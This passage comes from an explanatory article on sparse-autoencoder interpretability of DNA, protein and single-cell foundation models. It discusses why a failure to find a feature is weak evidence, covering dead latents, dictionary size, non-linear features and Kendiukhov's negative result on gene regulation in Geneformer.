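5. Repeat the autoencoder's training with several seeds and check that the latents behind the main claims return.
6. Change those latents and measure the effect on the model's predictions, alongside equally large changes in random directions.

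## What a failure to find features does and does not imply

Controls with random networks guard against crediting a model with features it never learned, but a researcher can also wrongly conclude that a model lacks a feature. If an autoencoder for a small DNA model has no latent for a known motif, the model may not have learned the motif, or may even be too small to represent it, but there are at least six other explanations. The table lists these eight, roughly in the order a researcher can test them.

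| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The autoencoder trained badly, or many of its latents are dead | Count the dead latents, subtract the mean activation and retrain |
| The feature is in another layer | Repeat the analysis on every layer |
| The dictionary is too small | Train larger dictionaries |
| The feature is too rare in the autoencoder's training data | Count its occurrences and retrain on data with many more |
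| The model doesn't store it as a single direction | Look for groups of related latents and train non-linear probes |
| No label describes it | Examine unlabelled latents and change them |
| The model didn't learn it | Compare probes on the trained model and a random copy, and test the model's predictions |
| The architecture can't represent it | Train several sizes directly on the task, or prove a limit |

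When labelled examples exist, training linear probes on the trained model and on a copy with random weights can shorten the search, as it did for possible checks in chess. If the probe fails in every layer of the trained model, a better autoencoder probably won't help, because each latent, like the probe, reads the activation vector along a single direction.

### Dead latents

Simon, Adams and Zou trained the same type of autoencoder on models of text, images, proteins and DNA (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They traced the difference to dimensions of the activation vector that have large values but barely change from token to token.

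To see how such dimensions kill latents, split the activation vector $x$ into its mean $\mu$ and the rest. Before training, when the biases are zero, a latent with encoder weights $w_i$ receives

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of −0.01 on the large dimension adds about −10 to $z_i$, so the latent is never active, while a weight of +0.01 makes it active on every token.

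Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Over 100,000 tokens, the share of latents that the ReLU keeps permanently at zero before training is about

$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about one in 100,000 when $\gamma$ is 1, and 30% when it is 8. TopK autoencoders lose even more, because some latents never rank among the $k$ largest. Training revives latents slowly. In artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% were still dead after 2 million steps.

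A sparse autoencoder can miss features that it would find if the mean were first subtracted from the activations. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, an ordinary autoencoder with 8,192 latents matched 73 of 187 Swiss-Prot concepts with an F1 above 0.7. Subtracting the mean raised the total to 127, so a researcher who had trained only the first autoencoder would have missed at least 54 concepts that the second one found. With the mean subtracted, an autoencoder with a quarter as many latents still matched 100 concepts.

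The exception was Evo1, a DNA model in which four directions out of 4,096 contained 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with these directions outcompeted most of the others, and about 58% of all latents were still dead after training. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removed the problem. Both conditions are easy to measure before training an autoencoder, and they were more common in biological models than in text models. A failure to find features in a small DNA model therefore means little until someone has checked for both conditions.

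### Layers, dictionary size and rare features

The best layer can change with the input. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tests how well each of the 12 layers of scFoundation, a model of gene activity in individual cells, reflects the measured effects of perturbing T cells. The best layer was the tenth for resting cells, the twelfth for cells stimulated for eight hours, and the sixth for cells stimulated for 48 hours. Neighbouring layers differed little, but a very early layer could do noticeably worse. For the eight-hour cells, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.24 in the first layer and 0.40 in the last.

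A larger dictionary doesn't always help either. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied what autoencoders fail to reconstruct in text models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. A linear map from the activation vector to the error vector explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance.

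In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the part of the error that the map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as L0 was fixed. Autoencoders trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly, and their latents were harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues suggest that the features a larger dictionary would eventually find are mostly in the predictable part. If so, a researcher can estimate whether a larger dictionary is worth training by fitting the map, which has only about 100,000 coefficients on a layer of width 320.

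The feature must also occur often enough in the autoencoder's training data. Engels and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that how often a concept occurs, such as a particular city or chemical element, predicts whether an autoencoder learns a feature for it. If a DNA motif occurs once in 100,000 letters, a million activation vectors contain about ten examples. A missing latent would then be unsurprising even if the DNA model represented the motif perfectly. To test whether rarity explains the missing latent, a researcher could run the same DNA model on thousands of sequences containing the motif and train a new autoencoder on those activations.

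### Features that are not single directions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need several dimensions. A feature qualified only if no rotation could split it into independent parts or parts that never occur together. They grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes in the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in the reconstructions from one group. The months and the years of the twentieth century also lay in order around circles in the reconstructions from other groups.

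A researcher looking for a single latent whose activity rises steadily from Monday to Sunday would find none, even though the order of the days is clear from a group of latents taken together. Checking groups of latents is therefore worthwhile before concluding that a feature is absent.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues also tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did.

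GPT-2 answered 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, even though it has the circular feature. A model can therefore represent something and still fail a behavioural test that depends on it.

Positions between the days are less clearly meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early" on a given day moved the activation towards the previous day, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a different direction, associated with "early" and "late",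 shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

They conclude that the circle of days behaves more like seven separate states. Ordinary latents can describe such states fairly well. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a latent pointing towards Monday has a value of 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, so a threshold between those values isolates Monday. The latents would miss only how the days are arranged. The magnitude codes in small recurrent networks are a more serious problem because no single latent can isolate the later tokens.

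### Latents without labels

An autoencoder may find a feature that no database describes. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes an experiment on Geneformer, another model of gene activity in single cells. The experiment ablated all 4,065 active latents in one layer, one at a time, and measured the effect on latents in later layers. Of the 20 latents with the most connections, eight had no biological annotation, so a study of only annotated latents would have skipped them.

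Unlabelled latents are common in these models. In AIDO.Cell, about 64% of latents had a significant annotation, compared with 34% of the raw activations, according to *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*. The unlabelled third of latents may include unknown biology, technical noise, or intermediate steps in the model's computation. Changing such a latent and measuring the effect can show whether the model uses it, but not necessarily what it represents.

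### How much a null result is worth

The value of a null result depends on how often the method finds features that are really there. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this. Suppose there is an even chance that a model represents a certain motif, and that the method reports a match 2% of the time when it doesn't. If the method finds a represented motif with probability $s$, the probability that the model represents the motif after a null result is

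$$P(\text{represented} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{1 - s}{(1 - s) + 0.98}$$

The table shows the result for three detection rates, along with the probability after a match.

| Detection rate $s$ | Probability after a null | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 94% |
| 57% | 30% | 97% |
| 95% | 5% | 98% |

If a method detects only 30% of the features a model has, a null result barely changes the initial 50% probability that the model has a given feature, while a match is still convincing. At a detection rate of 95%, a null result is almost as informative as a match. The strength of a null result therefore depends on its positive control, a test of the same method on features the model is known to have.

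The middle row comes from the ESM3 experiment. If all the matches there were genuine, ESM3 represents at least 127 of the concepts, so the ordinary autoencoder found at most 73 of 127, or 57%. Researchers can estimate the rate for a small model in a similar way, by choosing properties that a linear probe detects in the trained model but not in a random copy, and counting how many have a matching latent. These properties should be about as common and as complex as the one in question, because a method that finds every cytosine might still miss most motifs.

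Repeated null results can add up even when each one is weak evidence. With a detection rate of 30%, five independent null results would lower the probability that the model represents the motif from 50% to 16%. But five autoencoders trained on the same activations and scored against the same incomplete database are not independent, because they could all miss the motif for the same reason.

### A negative claim about gene regulation

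In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and of scGPT, a similar model. This version of Geneformer has 316 million parameters, far more than HyenaDNA or ESM-2-8M. About 52% of the Geneformer latents and 31% of the scGPT latents matched at least one entry, such as cell division or DNA repair, in a set of five biological databases. In a test of 50 well-annotated Geneformer latents, ablating one typically changed predictions for the genes in its annotation 2.4 times as much as predictions for other genes.

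The negative claim is about regulation, meaning which transcription factors control which genes. Kendiukhov used data from a human leukaemia cell line in which chosen genes were turned down with a technique called CRISPRi. The test covered 100 genes, including 48 for transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database. For each gene, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on 20 cells in which that gene was turned down and looked for latents in layer 11 that were more or less active than in control cells.

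At least one latent responded for 92 of the 100 genes. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors had responding latents whose most associated genes were enriched for the factor's known targets. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing this test by luck, we would expect two or three to pass.

Kendiukhov then trained another autoencoder on a mixture of the leukaemia cells and immune, kidney and lung cells, in case the original training data had been too narrow. This time 5 of the 48 factors passed, none of them among the original three. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the autoencoder. The change in which factors passed suggests that most of the passes were noise, but a test that rarely detects real regulation would give the same pattern.

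Several explanations from the first table are unlikely here. Kendiukhov subtracted the mean activation, and only 0.5% of the Geneformer latents were dead. The second autoencoder was also tried at layers 0, 5 and 17, where no more than four factors passed. Others remain possible. The dictionaries had only four times as many latents as dimensions, and the Geneformer ones left about 18% of the variance unexplained on average. TRRUST also lists only a fraction of real regulatory relationships.

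The highest possible score is also unclear. The cells had already reacted to the loss of the gene before Geneformer processed them, so even a model that only passed along each gene's activity could do well if the known targets had changed. Kendiukhov could estimate the maximum by applying the same enrichment test directly to the measured gene activity. If few transcription factors passed, the result for the latents would be weak evidence about Geneformer.

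The best evidence for the negative claim comes from a companion study of attention. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), Kendiukhov tried to predict which genes would change when another gene was turned down. Simple properties of each gene, such as how much its activity varied, gave an AUROC of 0.895. Adding Geneformer's attention between the two genes lowered the AUROC by 0.0004. With 559,720 pairs of genes, the test had more than a 99% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.005. The result was almost the same in a second cell type.

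Ablation also gave a null result. Removing the 50 attention heads that best matched TRRUST made no significant difference to the predictions, whereas removing 20 random heads slightly worsened them. These nulls are stronger evidence than the 3 out of 48 result because Kendiukhov knew how small an effect the main test could detect and checked that the ablations changed the model's internal activity. But they concern attention, and Geneformer could store regulatory information elsewhere. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that no method, including those in this study, has a decisive positive control for genome-wide regulation.

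A third study, *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (Kendiukhov, 2026), found a weak signal in scGPT. Kendiukhov compared 589 known pairs of transcription factor and target with 2,351 other pairs. Closeness within three directions of the first layer separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.602. Some of the signal remained after Kendiukhov removed the effect of genes being active in the same cells. The finding came from an automated search through 183 hypotheses, so it needs confirmation on new data. It doesn't directly contradict the CRISPRi result, because that test covered only Geneformer, and *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that such models encode information differently from one another.

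Finding the same signal in Geneformer for transcription factors not used in the search would count against the negative claim. An even more direct, behavioural test would be to reduce a transcription factor's expression in the input for a control cell and see whether Geneformer's predictions change more for that factor's targets than for other genes usually active alongside it.

A failed positive control could also weaken the claim. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) offers a suitable setting, since it trained scGPT from scratch on artificial cells generated from a known regulatory network of 128 genes. If such a model predicted the effects of perturbations correctly but its latents still failed Kendiukhov's test, 3 out of 48 would be weak evidence. This could realistically happen, since Schuster found that latents barely tracked the variables furthest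 removed from the gene counts.

### From "not learned" to "cannot be learned"

Geneformer's architecture might be able to learn regulation even if the trained model hasn't. Kendiukhov suspects the cause is the training objective, which rewards learning which genes are active together, and recommends training on perturbation data. Lack of memory is an unlikely explanation. Specifying one of 2,000 transcription factors and one of 20,000 genes takes about 25 bits, so a list of 100,000 such pairs would take 2.5 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 0.4% of what 316 million parameters could hold.

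GPT-2's failure at weekday arithmetic also reflects its training. Engels, Michaud and colleagues cite work on much smaller networks that learned modular arithmetic, the same kind of calculation, when trained only on that task. These networks also used circular representations. GPT-2 is therefore probably large enough to learn weekday arithmetic.

To show that size is the obstacle, researchers would need to train the same architecture at several sizes on the same data, with several seeds, until longer training stops helping. They should also train the smallest models directly on the property, using labelled examples. If a small model then succeeds, it had enough capacity and the original training was the problem. If small models keep failing where larger ones succeed, a size limit becomes likely. Each model also needs a behavioural test, because it might use the property in a form that neither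 latents nor probes detect.

Kendiukhov's attention study doesn't provide this comparison because it uses the 10-million-parameter and 316-million-parameter versions of Geneformer for different analyses.

Training runs can't rule out every possible setting of the weights, so showing that a model cannot compute a feature requires a proof. The proof is sometimes easy. For example, HyenaDNA reads DNA in one direction, so no setting of its weights could reliably detect a motif at the motif's first letter. For most features, the known capacity bounds are too loose to show whether the model could compute them.

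Experiments could support a weaker conclusion without a proof. Suppose several groups trained small models directly on a property, using methods that reliably detected similar properties, and the models failed every time while larger ones learned it from the same data. It would then be reasonable to believe that models of that size can't learn the property with current training methods. Nobody has yet published such results for regulatory features in DNA models with a few million parameters.
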